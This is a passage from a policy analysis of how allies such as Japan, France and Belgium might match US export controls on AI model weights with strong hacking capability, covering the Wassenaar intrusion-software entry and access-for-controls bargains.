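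Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technology to a foreign country or to a nonresident. Since 2022, Japan has also required permission to provide it to some residents who are under strong foreign influence, such as those who work for a foreign government. This is closer to the American deemed-export rule than anything in the EU regulation, but it depends on ties to a foreign state and not simply on citizenship. Japan also has rules for unlisted items, and its trade ministry can tell an exporter to apply for permission.

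One existing Wassenaar entry might already cover some models. In 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control software specially designed to generate, command or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that defeat a computer's defenses to take data or change how it runs. The EU, Britain and Japan have all adopted the entry. The hypothetical cyber model could plausibly qualify if its developer built it mainly to write such programs. The general model probably wouldn't, because its developer designed it for many purposes. The entry does not cover software in the public domain, so the Chinese base model would remain uncontrolled.

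The entry gives allies a shared starting point. Extending it to models that pass an agreed hacking test would be a smaller step than creating a general control on AI. Allies could agree on the wording outside Wassenaar, as they did with quantum computers.

### Whether an ally would have a reason to match

Whether an ally would use its legal power depends on what it has to control and what it would get in return.

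Matching controls would matter most in an allied country with its own frontier developer. No American ally clearly has one today, but if Mistral trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, France would have a security reason to control the weights whatever Washington did. The French government would not want Russian intelligence to have the model, and European leaders largely accepted in June that such models are dangerous.

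France would also have commercial reasons to keep the control narrow. Many of Mistral's customers would be choosing it to avoid depending on American decisions, and a French rule that copied the American list of forbidden users would make the company less attractive to them. Mistral could also gain customers whenever Washington cut off an American model. The most likely result is a French control that allows free movement inside the EU and leaves licensing decisions to France, much as the Dutch government insisted on making its own decisions about ASML's machines. This would give Washington a matching control on the worst buyers, but not a worldwide ban.

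A country that only uses American models, such as Belgium, would give up little by adopting a matching control, but the control would not achieve much either. Belgium could help more by guarding American weights held in its data centers and investigating front companies that hide foreign users. US reexport rules already cover those weights, but American officials cannot inspect a Belgian building without Belgian help.

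Such a country might adopt the control anyway, out of solidarity or because the EU list changed. Supporters of a ban could then correctly say that allies had followed, even though the new law would not cut off any supply.

An offer of access gives a user country its first real reason to adopt controls. BIS could use its existing Implemented Export Controls exception as a template and waive the license for sending weights to any country that adopted an agreed control. It could do the same for remote access if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. Countries without a developer would have to promise something more useful than a rule about their own exports, such as checks on local users and penalties for passing access to others.

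Whether a government accepts depends on how much it values the access, how likely it thinks the promise is to last, and what the control would cost. Suppose it values a four-month lead over downloadable models at €200 million a year for its hospitals, utilities and banks, but sees only a 50% chance that Washington will keep its word. The expected benefit is €100 million a year, so it should accept if enforcement, lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation would together cost less than that.

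The 18 partners that Washington favored in January 2025 got no special treatment in June 2026, which gives allies reason to doubt that a new promise would last. An ally should therefore want the exception in a published regulation, with a notice period before withdrawal. Britain's experience also gives allies less reason to adopt controls in exchange for access, since lobbying restored its testing institute's access in October and Britain is not known to have promised a control in return.

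Washington could instead threaten allies, as the MATCH Act would over chipmaking tools. With models, the only comparable threat is to withhold access to American ones, and a country that had already lost access in June might respond by paying for a second supplier.

The offer is therefore most persuasive to the countries whose matching controls would matter least. A country with no frontier developer would gain a model it cannot build, in return for restricting exports it doesn't have. If France had a model as good as Mythos 5, its export controls would matter far more to Washington, but it would need the American model much less.
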